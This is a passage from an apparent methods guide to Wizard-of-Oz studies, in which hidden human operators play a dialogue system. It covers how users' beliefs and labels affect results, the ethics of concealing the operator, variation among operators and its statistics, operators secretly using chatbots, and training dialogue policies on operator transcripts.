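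The headroom is 20 if all users believe they are talking to a machine. It falls to 14 if they all believe they are talking to a person, because they then write a fuller first message, which leaves less to ask about. If only the users in the human-run condition realise they are talking to a person, the trial compares 92 with 70 and gives a headroom of 22. A belief shared by both conditions would not change the headroom if it raised both rows by the same amount.

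### The early case for deception

In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argue that researchers should hide the operator from users. People adapt their language to whoever they are addressing, such as a child or a foreigner, and presumably to a computer as well. Some of the differences researchers had found involved features people hardly control, such as how often they use pronouns and other expressions that refer back to something. Someone who knows that a person is replying therefore can't produce the right kind of language just by pretending to use a computer.

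Fraser and Gilbert say they argued against deceiving participants, on ethical grounds, in *Simulating speech systems* (1991). Their experiment in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (1991) suggests a compromise. They asked people to make flight enquiries and told them nothing about the nature of the service. The participants decided for themselves that they were talking to a computer, and their 100 calls differed significantly from 100 flight enquiries between people.

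A telephone service at a British defence research site came closer to isolating the effect of users' beliefs. In *Experiences Collecting Genuine Spoken Enquiries using WOZ Techniques*, Moore and Morris describe how staff could ring one of two numbers for help planning a car journey. The same operator answered both, but a device made the operator's voice sound robotic on one line. Callers used 4.2 words per turn with the robotic voice and 7.9 with the natural one. They said "please" or "thank you" in 27 percent of their turns with the robotic voice and 7 percent with the natural one, although Dahlbäck and colleagues had wondered whether anyone would bother to be polite to a computer.

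The voice alone might explain this, since people may keep things short when a voice is odd to listen to. But two unusual calls suggest that callers' beliefs mattered too. One caller apologised for having thought the operator sounded like a machine, then talked as people did on the other line, although the voice was still robotic. In another call, the operator forgot to switch off the device until after the greeting, and the caller went on talking as if to a machine even when the voice became normal. There were only 22 calls in all, so this is suggestive at best. *Results of an Exercise to Collect 'Genuine' Spoken Enquiries Using WOZ Techniques* (Moore and Browning, 1992) reports 44 more calls, in which callers were again briefer and more businesslike with the robotic voice. But many callers in this follow-up asked the robotic voice what the service could do, which no one in the pilot had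 done.

### The same reply under different labels

These studies are about how people talk. Researchers can test how belief affects the way people receive a reply by giving everyone the same text and changing only its stated author.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a person or AI. They found the reply more empathic and supportive when they thought it came from a person. A class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the effect reported for one of the studies as d = 0.34, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two averages. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's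 *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label hardly mattered when the reply expressed understanding of the person's feelings, but it did matter when the reply expressed shared feelings or care.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker effect of labelling. In the first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. They rated the model's advice 0.41 standard deviations higher for quality. The label had no significant effect under the study's strict threshold, although the model's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 when labelled human and 3.91 when labelled AI, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. After a second experiment with 500 people, Festor and colleagues concluded that there was only limited evidence of a bias against text labelled as AI. If the AI label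 does lower ratings of this kind of advice, the effect is probably small.

The penalty may disappear when the outcome isn't a rating of the reply. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages about policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who thought AI had written the message moved about one point less than those who thought a person had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conversations may work similarly. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes earlier research in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. A developer testing clarifying questions should therefore worry less about users' beliefs when measuring whether the internet connection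 works afterwards than when measuring how well users felt understood.

Users' trust can also depend on whether they think both humans and AI are involved. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises a study by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and said that AI had written some of them. This lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Researchers who tell participants that some of them will get a person and others a machine may therefore create the distrust they are trying to measure.

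Saying nothing, as Fraser and Gilbert did, is not neutral either. Their callers all seem to have reached the same conclusion, but when the political messages had no label, 39 percent of readers thought a person had written them, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), the average trust rating was 3.69 when the stated source was human, 2.93 when it was AI, and 2.83 when there was no stated source. If a text trial leaves users to guess, those in the same condition may therefore hold different beliefs.

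### What kind of machine users expect

Users who believe they are talking to a machine may still expect very different things from it. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues hired five customer-support professionals to play a travel-booking chatbot. Before using it to choose a hotel and flights, participants read that the bot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", or they read no description. The operators searched a fixed database, kept their replies emotionally neutral, and did not know which description each participant had seen.

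After exclusions, 140 people remained. These are their average ratings out of 5:

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People who expected little were pleasantly surprised, and the gap in willingness to keep using the bot was about 0.7 standard deviations. People who read a warm description, such as the toddler or the professional, wrote more, chatted about four minutes longer, and said they would be more willing to cooperate with the bot.

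A second study with 120 people used five descriptions of the bot, from toddler to trained professional. Only the toddler description significantly raised willingness to use the bot, so lowering expectations may not help unless they are very low. Low expectations also reduced interest in trying the bot. Among 80 other people who saw only a description, interest averaged 1.5 out of 5 for the less competent characters and 2.95 for the more competent ones.

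A description can therefore shift ratings more than many behaviours would. If a developer describes the control version as "our assistant" and the human-run version as "our new expert assistant", the difference in ratings will reflect both the behaviour and the description. Participants in both conditions should read the same description, preferably the one the product will have. Khadpe and colleagues also hid the description from the operators, since an operator who expects users to be disappointed might work harder to please them.

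### A known human, a hidden human and an assistant

*Exploring Conversational Search With Humans, Assistants, and Wizards* (Vtyurina, Savenkov et al., 2017) compared a hidden operator with one that users knew about. Twenty-one students researched three topics through Facebook Messenger, with up to ten minutes for each. For one topic, they knew a person was replying. For another, the same kind of operator posed as an experimental automatic system. For the third, the researchers passed messages to and from Google Assistant.

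| | Known human | Hidden human | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Quiz on the topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Participants who liked it best | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The remaining three participants said their choice would depend on what they wanted to do. Satisfaction with the known and hidden humans did not differ significantly. Vtyurina and colleagues concluded that people have no bias against automatic systems that work well enough, but their evidence does not fully support this. With 21 participants, the difference of 0.3 points could be chance or a real effect about as large as those in the labelling experiments. The known human could also reword prepared passages more freely than the hidden one, so the label was not the only difference. The low ratings for Google Assistant don't show whether belief affected satisfaction, because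 it gave worse answers and often lost track of the conversation.

The result does not necessarily contradict the case for deception, because Dahlbäck and colleagues were concerned with language, which people might change without being any more or less satisfied. The students' comments support the case. Four felt uncomfortable when they knew they were talking to a human. They worried about asking too many questions or seeming stupid, or did not know how to end the conversation. Someone who holds back like this may also feel obliged to answer a clarifying question from a person but ignore the same question from a machine. If so, an open trial would overestimate how useful the question is.

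### Scenarios that supply the words

Researchers can distort participants' wording as well as their beliefs before a session starts. Dahlbäck and colleagues warn that if the instructions specify exactly what information to look for, participants will type the researchers' phrases instead of their own. They recommend using a scenario, which is a task with several acceptable outcomes and more than one way to reach them. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on speech systems, gives the example of meeting an aunt who is flying to London from Hong Kong that evening. The participant has to decide what to ask, such as the time, the airport and the terminal. RoomLine's picture tasks served the same purpose.

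A scenario also gives participants a goal. Khadpe and colleagues told participants which cities to consider and suggested that they think about wifi, breakfast and a spa. They found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used under different descriptions of the system, and say the highly structured task may be the reason. Vtyurina and colleagues gave participants more freedom by showing them the quiz only after the chat, so that nobody could work through its questions.

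Clarifying questions are especially sensitive to this. If the card for the slow-internet scenario includes the fact that only the laptop is affected, many participants will copy that into their first message, and the assistant will have nothing to ask. If the card leaves it out, participants cannot answer when asked. In both cases the question looks useless, though it might help a customer who knows the answer but hasn't thought to mention it. Researchers could instead give participants a faulty connection and let them check it themselves.

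Even then, participants have little reason to care about the connection. Dahlbäck and colleagues think that people pretending to buy a holiday will use pronouns as they normally do, but may compare fewer options than they would if they were spending their own money. The route-planning service avoided this problem because many of its callers had real journeys to make. Real users matter much more in a trial of whether questions lead to better decisions than in a study of grammar.

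### Checking what users believed

A manipulation check measures whether participants believed what the researchers wanted them to believe. Asking "Did you think this was a person?" can plant the suspicion, so Khadpe and colleagues asked how participants thought the system worked technically. Two people independently read the answers and identified the same 13 participants as suspecting a human was involved. Most of the 13 had noticed a typing error or a long delay.

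Participants can remember a label without believing it. Festor and colleagues asked participants to recall their instructions, and removed 288 of 931 people for getting them wrong. In the study of political messages, the researchers asked participants who they thought the author was. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, compared with 89 percent of those who saw the human label.

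Khadpe and colleagues excluded the 13 suspicious participants, which is common practice but can bias a comparison. Suppose a human-run trial of clarifying questions solves 90 of 100 problems, against 70 in the control condition. Ten users in the human-run condition suspect they are talking to a person because their problems are difficult and the replies are slow, and only five of these ten get a solution. Excluding them raises the success rate to 85 out of 90, or 94 percent, and the headroom from 20 to 24 points. The increase comes entirely from removing the hardest cases from one condition. Khadpe and colleagues ran less risk of this because operators replied in every condition.

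Exclusions can also unbalance the groups when everyone reads the same texts. Festor and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups, each of which probably began with about 310. After the exclusions, 268 remained with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label. Those who remained may have read more carefully in some groups than in others. It is safer to ask the same question in every condition and report the results with and without the people who failed it.

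An impressive reply can shape what users believe they are talking to, so comparing believers with doubters does not solve the problem. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians read psychological advice without knowing its source, and about 94 percent preferred the advice they thought an expert had written. They could not tell which was which, so many may have assumed that the better advice came from the expert.

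Users now also suspect that AI is involved in replies presented as human. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who thought AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic, although participants may also have become suspicious because the reply felt cold. Researchers who truthfully tell users that a person is typing can no longer assume that users will believe them. It may be easier to convince users that a hidden operator is an AI, since fluent text no longer reveals that a person is writing.

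### Consent and the hidden reader

Dahlbäck and colleagues interviewed every participant afterwards, explained the deception and offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. Nobody complained, which they suggest may be because nobody felt embarrassed. That may depend on the task, since learning that one has followed a fake machine's moral advice is probably more embarrassing than learning that a travel agent was not a computer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had participants answer moral dilemmas after hearing answers from a supposedly autonomous AI, which were really recordings played by a hidden operator. Many of these answers went against common moral norms, and participants went along with them significantly more when the voice gave reasons (d = 0.80). An ethics committee approved the study, and participants gave written consent and learned the truth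 afterwards.

Debriefing is a weaker remedy when people reveal something private. Someone who believes only software will read a message may mention an illness or a debt that they would not tell a stranger. The researchers can delete the record, but the operator has already read it. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave up on simulating a tax adviser partly because people did not want to discuss their own taxes in an experiment. The advertisements for the route-planning service did not mention an experiment, although the researchers recorded the calls. Doing the same seems hard to defend for an assistant that people might ask about medical or financial problems.

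Researchers can get consent without revealing the operator's role by telling everyone beforehand that staff will read the conversation as it happens and that some details of the study will be explained later. This warning will make some participants more guarded, but the effect should be similar in both conditions if both include it.

If even this would mislead people about something they care about, researchers can tell them about the operator, as Skantze did in his campus study. In a trial where a model writes the replies and an operator only decides when to ask a question, researchers can accurately tell users that an AI assistant is replying and that a person may guide it. If an operator also watches the control sessions, users in both conditions can be given the same description. To test separately whether the description matters, the developer can have a model ask the same questions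 with and without a person watching, and tell users the truth each time.

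## Which operators set the ceiling and how to estimate it

A hidden operator has to keep users convinced that a machine is replying while performing the behaviour well and consistently for every user. The human ceiling depends on how well the operator does this, so it helps to know what operators do before deciding whom to hire and how many.

### What operators do during a session

Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, filmed their own study, in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood with the participant and explained each task. Another sat nearby and controlled the robot while appearing only to observe.

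The operator chose a prepared reply on a laptop, typed in any missing word and sent it to a speech synthesiser, then started the robot from a tablet. Choosing a zone for the robot to clean could take 30 seconds, so the operator chose the nearest one, where most people began, before the participant had spoken. If a participant told the robot to stop, the operator sent it back to its dock, because it lost track of its position if it stopped in the middle of the floor. The robot paused for about half a minute before going to the dock, so it seemed to have obeyed.

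The script could not cover everything people said. When an early participant used "move", which was not yet an accepted command, the operator decided on the spot to allow it, wrote the decision on a sticky note, and accepted the word from then on. In other cases, the operator found it harder to be consistent. The script required the robot to ask where to clean if a request named no place. But when one participant announced a plan to direct the robot to a new area, the operator replied that the robot did not understand. Porcheron and colleagues say this could count as an operator error, although the participant may have been about to give further directions.

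Operators can improvise with little harm in a study of how people phrase commands. In a trial, though, early users may then meet a different behaviour from later ones. If researchers assign users to conditions at random throughout, this can't create a false gain, but the headroom will be an average over several versions of the behaviour. It is better to let operators improvise in a pilot and settle the rules before the trial.

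Operators also have a lot to attend to. Schlögl and colleagues watched a researcher operate an early version of their broadband adviser over 11 sessions. She had helped to build the experiment, but still had trouble finding the right reply, especially late in a session, when she had to look in two parts of the screen. The software filtered the replies automatically, but she kept changing the filters needlessly. She said afterwards that she had felt lost. She also misjudged how long customers took to read, and sent further messages before they had finished.

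Better software can help the operator by showing whether the user is still reading and keeping common replies in a fixed place. One researcher whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed suggested letting software simulate the planned system's errors and delays, so that the operator can concentrate on one well-defined task.

Nine of their 20 interviewees named the operator's delays as a problem, and seven named inconsistency. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, measured how much the equipment contributes to delay. Five new operators, each with an hour's practice, discussed ethical dilemmas with 25 people through a robotic head. Every operator used three interfaces:

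| | Transcript, prepared replies | Live sound, prepared replies | Headset, operator's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot replied | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Users' rating of its intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.95 |
| Operators' workload score | 3.18 | 3.09 | 4.04 |
| Operators' usability rating, from 0 to 100 | 38 | 62 | 43 |

Live sound alone cut the gap by four seconds and made the robot seem more intelligent, with the same operators and prepared replies. A ceiling therefore depends on the operator's equipment as well as on the operator. But researchers can't give operators sound if the planned system will get only a transcript, because sound would then be privileged information. The headset was the fastest but the most tiring, which would matter more in a full day's work than in five-minute conversations.

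Practice improves an operator's performance over the first sessions, and fatigue probably lowers it during a long shift. If an operator runs all the human-run sessions in the morning and the control sessions in the afternoon, either change can be mistaken for an effect of the behaviour. Researchers can mix the conditions within each shift, keep shifts short and rotate operators. They can also train operators on mock conversations until their performance stops improving. Schlögl and colleagues suggest showing operators their response times, consistency and range of replies, which would help them decide when they have practised enough.

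An operator who hopes the behaviour will succeed may also try harder when performing it. To prevent this, the operator can draft a clarifying question in every session and let software decide at random whether to send it. The operator then puts the same effort into both conditions, at least until the user's next message reveals the condition. Whoever judges whether the user's problem was solved should not know the condition either.

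### Two operators with the same rules

Trained operators following the same written rules can still behave differently. In *Improving the Reliability and Validity of Wizard-of-Oz Methods*, Li (2012) had an experienced operator run a simulated home assistant on one day and a newly trained operator run it for the same user on the next, with both following the same rules. When speech was unclear, the experienced operator tended to guess and carry on, while the new one asked the user to repeat or confirm. The user knew nothing about the operators but noticed that the system had changed and thought it was unstable.

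This is weak evidence, because Li's series of comparisons had only three users, all colleagues, and the experienced operator always went first. But the two operators disagreed about when to ask clarifying questions, which is what a trial of this behaviour is supposed to test. If the rules leave that decision to the operator, the trial measures each operator's policy, and researchers need to know how much these policies differ.

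Published studies rarely make this possible. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. Only 3.7 percent reported measuring operator errors and 5.4 percent reported training operators, or two or three experiments each. Some of the other researchers may have trained their operators without reporting it. While 90.7 percent of the experiments limited what the operator could do, only 11 percent limited what the operator could perceive, so most of these operators may have had privileged information.

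Riek proposed reporting guidelines, but nobody seems to have counted the same items since, so it is hard to tell whether reporting has improved. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (Baptista De Lima, Hough and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update, which does not suggest much progress. Of 14 recent papers on operator-controlled robots, only three discussed delay, and only two described systems that could reproduce the timing of actions.

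Some researchers follow the guidelines. In *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on whether people accept gifts from a robot, the operator practised in a pilot and followed a fixed script. If the operator made an error, the researchers either excluded that participant's data or added a note to it. Excluding these sessions makes sense for studying how people react to a scripted robot, but it would inflate an estimate of the human ceiling, because mistakes are part of an operator's performance. Researchers estimating a ceiling should count these sessions, and can report a second figure without them.

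### Novices, typical staff and experts

To test the assistant that asks about slow home internet, an operator needs to understand internet faults, ask good questions and work the software quickly. Few people start with all three skills. Schlögl and colleagues note that the designer of an experiment usually acts as its operator. This may bias the result, but they suspect that outsiders who know the subject better would struggle without a lot of training. A technician who has never used the software might do worse than a designer who knows little about routers, and the score would then reflect the software more than the clarifying questions.

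The earlier invented example, in which the control condition solves 70 problems in every hundred, had only ordinary and skilled operators. Adding newcomers and a best-of-six score shows how widely the headroom can vary:

| Operators | Problems solved per 100 | Headroom | Surviving share of an assistant that solves 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers in their first sessions | 75 | 5 | 3.00 |
| The same people after practice | 80 | 10 | 1.50 |
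| The highest scorer among six of them | 87 | 17 | 0.88 |
| Technicians trained on the software | 90 | 20 | 0.75 |

The row a developer needs depends on the decision. Trained technicians make sense for finding out whether a behaviour is worth training, since a null result from newcomers would mean little. If the question is whether an assistant could match an existing support team, the right comparison is with the team's ordinary staff, chosen at random rather than by their manager. Newcomers are useful mainly for learning how hard the behaviour is to pick up.

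Researchers can also pool operators in several ways, which give very different results. An average over all the operators describes typical performance. A majority vote can do better. Suppose three operators judge whether a message is ambiguous, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90 percent of cases. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to find the same messages hard. Researchers could also count a case as correct if any of the three got it right, which would give 99 percent under the same assumption. The three could not have achieved that score together, because when they disagreed, nobody knew which of them was right.

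### Why the best operator's score is too high

The score of 87 in the table is partly luck. Suppose all six practised operators would solve 80 percent of problems in the long run. If each handles 50 users, their scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. On average, the highest of the six scores will be 1.27 standard errors, or about 7 points, above the true value. A researcher who picks the top scorer after seeing the results and treats that score as the human ceiling will report a headroom of 17 points instead of 10. The developer may then abandon a good assistant because its gain looks too small compared with the inflated headroom.

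The simplest remedy is to pick the best operator from one set of sessions and measure the ceiling in another, with new users. In this example, the chosen operator's score would fall to about 80. An operator who really is better than the others will still lead in the new sessions.

If there is no time for more sessions, researchers can estimate how much of the lead is real:

estimated skill = group average + r × (operator's score − group average)

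r = variance in true skill ÷ (variance in true skill + variance due to chance)

If operators' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance in skill is 25. The variance due to chance is 5.7 squared, or about 32, so r is 25 ÷ 57, or 0.44. An operator who scored 90 in a group that averaged 80 would have an estimated skill of 84.4.

Luck matters less when each operator has many sessions. In the library's book-title experiment, the seven operators handled about 600 requests each, so chance would move a score by only a point or two. The best operator scored at least 12 points higher than each of the five weakest.

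### Counting users instead of sessions

Repeated sessions with the same person are not independent evidence. Someone with a strong accent will probably have trouble in every call, so ten calls from that person reveal less than one call each from ten people. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike such sessions are. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people:

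ρ = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people)

If ρ is 0, sessions with the same person are no more alike than sessions with different people. If ρ is 1, every session with the same person has the same outcome.

To see the effect on a trial, suppose each person has m sessions and each session's outcome has variance σ². If the sessions were independent, the variance of the person's average would be σ² ÷ m. But each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of sessions also adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the total. The variance of the average is therefore

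(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

RoomLine's 12 non-native speakers, for example, made 111 calls, or 9.25 each. Nobody has published ρ for these calls, but if it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 8.25 × 0.2, or 2.65, and the 111 calls would be equivalent to about 42 independent ones.

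The reported success rates, 31.6 and 57.4 percent, fit 18 successes in 57 calls in the control condition and 31 in 54 in the human-run condition. If all the calls were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the headroom would run from about 8 to 44 percentage points. With a design effect of 2.65, it runs from about −3 to 55. The interval includes zero whenever ρ is above about 0.13, which is quite possible for calls from people with different accents. The gain in completed tasks is therefore less certain than it looks, although the lower word error rate after the operator's choices is separate evidence that those choices helped.

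### How many operators a trial needs

The same arithmetic applies to operators, and the design effect can be much larger because one operator may run hundreds of sessions. Suppose again that operators' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80 percent. This corresponds to a ρ of only 0.016. Here is what happens to a human-run condition with 300 users, one session each:

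| Operators | Sessions each | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5.7 | 53 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.5 | 118 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.9 | 156 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 206 | 2.8 |

With one operator, adding sessions hardly reduces the standard error. It would stay at 5 points even with a million users, because the trial would still have sampled only one person's way of performing the behaviour. A trial with one operator also gives no estimate of how much operators vary, so the researchers would have no way to check the 5 points assumed in this example. They might report the standard error of 2.3 points that they would get by ignoring differences between operators.

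One operator, Bohus, was enough to show that a better policy exists, but not what another operator would achieve or how close Bohus came to the ceiling.

Researchers who have several operators can analyse users and operators together in a mixed-effects model:

outcome = average + effect of the condition + user's difference + operator's difference + remaining variation

The model treats the users and operators as random effects, that is, as samples from larger populations, and estimates how much the members of each population vary. Miniota and colleagues used such a model to compare their three interfaces. Every operator used all three, so one who was better than the others with every interface could not distort the comparison. An operator who was good with only one interface still could, and accounting for this requires another term in the model.

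Five operators are still very few for measuring how operators differ. If their skills follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and chance in each operator's score adds further uncertainty. Miniota and colleagues recognised this problem and analysed their operators' questionnaires and interviews without statistical tests. A developer with a fixed budget will usually learn more from ten operators with 30 sessions each than from three with 100 each, unless training an operator is very expensive.

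### Human baselines for testing AI models

Reports that compare AI models with people often omit the same details. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

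Kang and colleagues then showed that such details can determine whether a model beats people. They took 960 questions from ten of these tests and reduced each to a choice between two answers. Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the image. They averaged 66.9 percent accuracy when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterward, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 models did better than people in the first case, but only six did in the second.

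Kang and colleagues point out that even 81.0 percent was not a human ceiling. Participants could not zoom in, and they scored 60.6 percent on one test that depends on small details, compared with a published human score of 98.95 percent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole test in its original format, but a developer who took 60.6 percent as the limit of human ability would still be badly wrong. An operator's score could understate human ability in the same way if the operator had the same text as the assistant but a slower search tool.

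AI companies should report tool access under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for describing tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For a human baseline, they should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the company recruited them, their results, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. A company with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps across the industry, for example in describing the conditions under which the models were tested.

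The same list would suit a report on operators, plus each operator's training, errors and number of sessions. The report should also include how the researchers paid them. A flat fee per session rewards operators for finishing quickly, so they may skip a useful question. A bonus for each solved problem encourages effort, but it also encourages operators to use methods the trial forbids. Kang and colleagues checked participants' effort with eight simple attention tests, and 84 of the 100 people in their main online study passed all of them. An operator's effort is harder to check this way, because someone can pay attention throughout and still send the first adequate reply that comes to mind.

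### Operators who secretly use a language model

An operator under time pressure can paste a user's message into a chatbot and send back the answer. There seem to be no published figures on how often operators do this, but there are several for people who take part in online studies for pay:

- According to Stanford GSB, Xu, Zhang and Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Nearly a third admitted using a language model in some of their survey work.
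- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24 percent of workers used a model although the researchers had asked them not to. In its own study on Prolific, which lacked protection against bots, 45 percent of participants behaved in ways that suggested AI use.
- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated respondents among 5,200 on ten platforms. It found 11 to 16 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and at most 1 percent elsewhere. Most of these looked like older scripted bots.

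These figures measure different things, from a single lapse at any time to software completing a whole survey, so they can't be combined into one rate. Operators may cheat less because they have to reply within seconds and someone may be watching. But they get harder questions than most survey participants, which gives them more reason to look for help.

If operators secretly use a chatbot, the trial can still show that a better policy exists for the planned assistant, provided that users do better and the chatbot had only the information the assistant would have. But the trial no longer shows a human ceiling. If the developer then trains a model similar to the chatbot, its surviving share may be close to 1 only because the measure compares two similar models. If only some operators use a chatbot, the differences between operators will partly reflect who used one. Operators may also expose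 users' private messages to a company the users don't know.

Suspicious wording is a poor guide to whether an operator used AI, because operators are supposed to write like an AI assistant. Yet wording is what researchers tend to notice. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their own studies. Most of these 44 had noticed an AI-like style, and only five had used detection software. Checks on the quality of the answers may not work either. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes that real AI agents put through the ten-platform study's survey matched or beat the average person on nearly every measure of quality.

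Newer countermeasures therefore check how people produce an answer. Prolific introduced a check for AI-written free text in May 2025 and, according to Bradley, added a check for automated agents in February 2026 that monitors behaviour throughout a study. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) combines records of browser-tab switching with attention checks, and also tests ways to discourage AI use. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song are running a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants until the end of December 2026 to study the economic causes of AI use (*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, 2026).

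A developer has more control over a few operators than a survey researcher has over thousands of strangers. Operators can work in the same room, on computers that reach only the permitted tools, and the software can record whether they type or paste each reply. Pasting alone doesn't prove that an operator used AI, since they may keep a file of stock answers. Asking operators afterwards whether they used AI also helps, with a promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay or future work, much as Xu and colleagues promised their participants. If many operators say they would have liked AI help, the developer can add a condition in which they use a model openly, and measure what it contributes.

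## Training dialogue systems on operator transcripts

A human-run trial also records how people performed the behaviour, and a developer can train a system on that record. For each turn, the software should save the state (everything the operator could see), the operator's action and, once it is known, the outcome. In a trial of the assistant that asks about slow home internet, these might be the conversation so far, the question the operator sent, and whether the connection worked the next day.

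There are two main ways to learn from such a log. In imitation learning, the system learns to predict what an operator would do in each state. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

sum over all logged turns of log π(action taken | state)

This formula doesn't include the outcome, so the system copies bad choices as readily as good ones. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to increase the total reward over a conversation. It can outperform the operators, but it needs someone to practise on and a reward that reflects what users want.

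In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021) had operators help 30 professional programmers with unfamiliar software libraries. Eberhart and colleagues explain that a system shouldn't simply copy such operators, because a person can't search a large body of documentation as fast as a program can and may try several strategies during one study. They recommend using the transcripts to define a reinforcement learning problem, which needs a list of actions, a description of the state, a simulated user and a reward function. They did not build such a setup themselves, but two other researchers already had.

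### A music player trained on 21 sessions

*Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008) proposed a way to train a system when no prototype exists to collect data with. Rieser and Lemon give their fullest account in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011). Their system was a voice-controlled music player for cars. When a search finds many songs, the player has to decide whether to ask another question or present the results, and whether to read them aloud or show them on a screen.

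Six operators served 21 German-speaking users, who were also steering a driving simulator. The operators could say anything, which a synthetic voice repeated to the user, and they could also display a list. To imitate recognition errors, software deleted words from 40 percent of what users said before the operator saw it. The operators took 793 turns and presented search results in 177 of them.

The operators were not especially good at combining speech and screen. One user who asked for "Layla" got a screen with 142 versions of the song. Operators' average user ratings on this skill ranged from 1.67 to 3.5 out of 5.

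Rieser and Lemon built three things from these sessions:

1. **An imitation policy.** Out of 16 features of the situation, only the number of search results predicted whether operators spoke or used the screen. The learned rule was to read out fewer than four results and display four or more, and it matched about 94 percent of the operators' choices in data kept back for testing. Nothing predicted when operators would stop asking and present results, so the policy did this 48 percent of the time, as often as they had.
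2. **A simulated user.** This program replied to the system with the same kinds of reply as the real users, such as adding a detail or repeating one, and about as often. A quarter of the possible combinations of system action and user reply never occurred in the sessions. To fill these gaps, Rieser and Lemon grouped similar system actions and pooled the replies to them. They tested the policies on a second simulated user, which stayed closer to the data.
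3. **A reward function.** They used the questionnaires to predict how easy users found a task:

reward = −20.2 × number of turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The presentation score was highest when about 15 results were shown on the screen, and negative when four or more were read aloud. The formula explained only 14 percent of the variation in users' ratings.

The reinforcement learner then trained in about 20,000 simulated conversations. Afterwards, 17 people did six tasks with each policy, typing in English while counting objects in a driving simulation.

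| | Imitation, simulated user | Reinforcement, simulated user | Imitation, real users | Reinforcement, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Results shown on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −1,741 | 44 | −628 | 38 |
| Ease of the task, out of 7 | | | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Willingness to use it in future, out of 7 | | | 3.86 | 4.68 |

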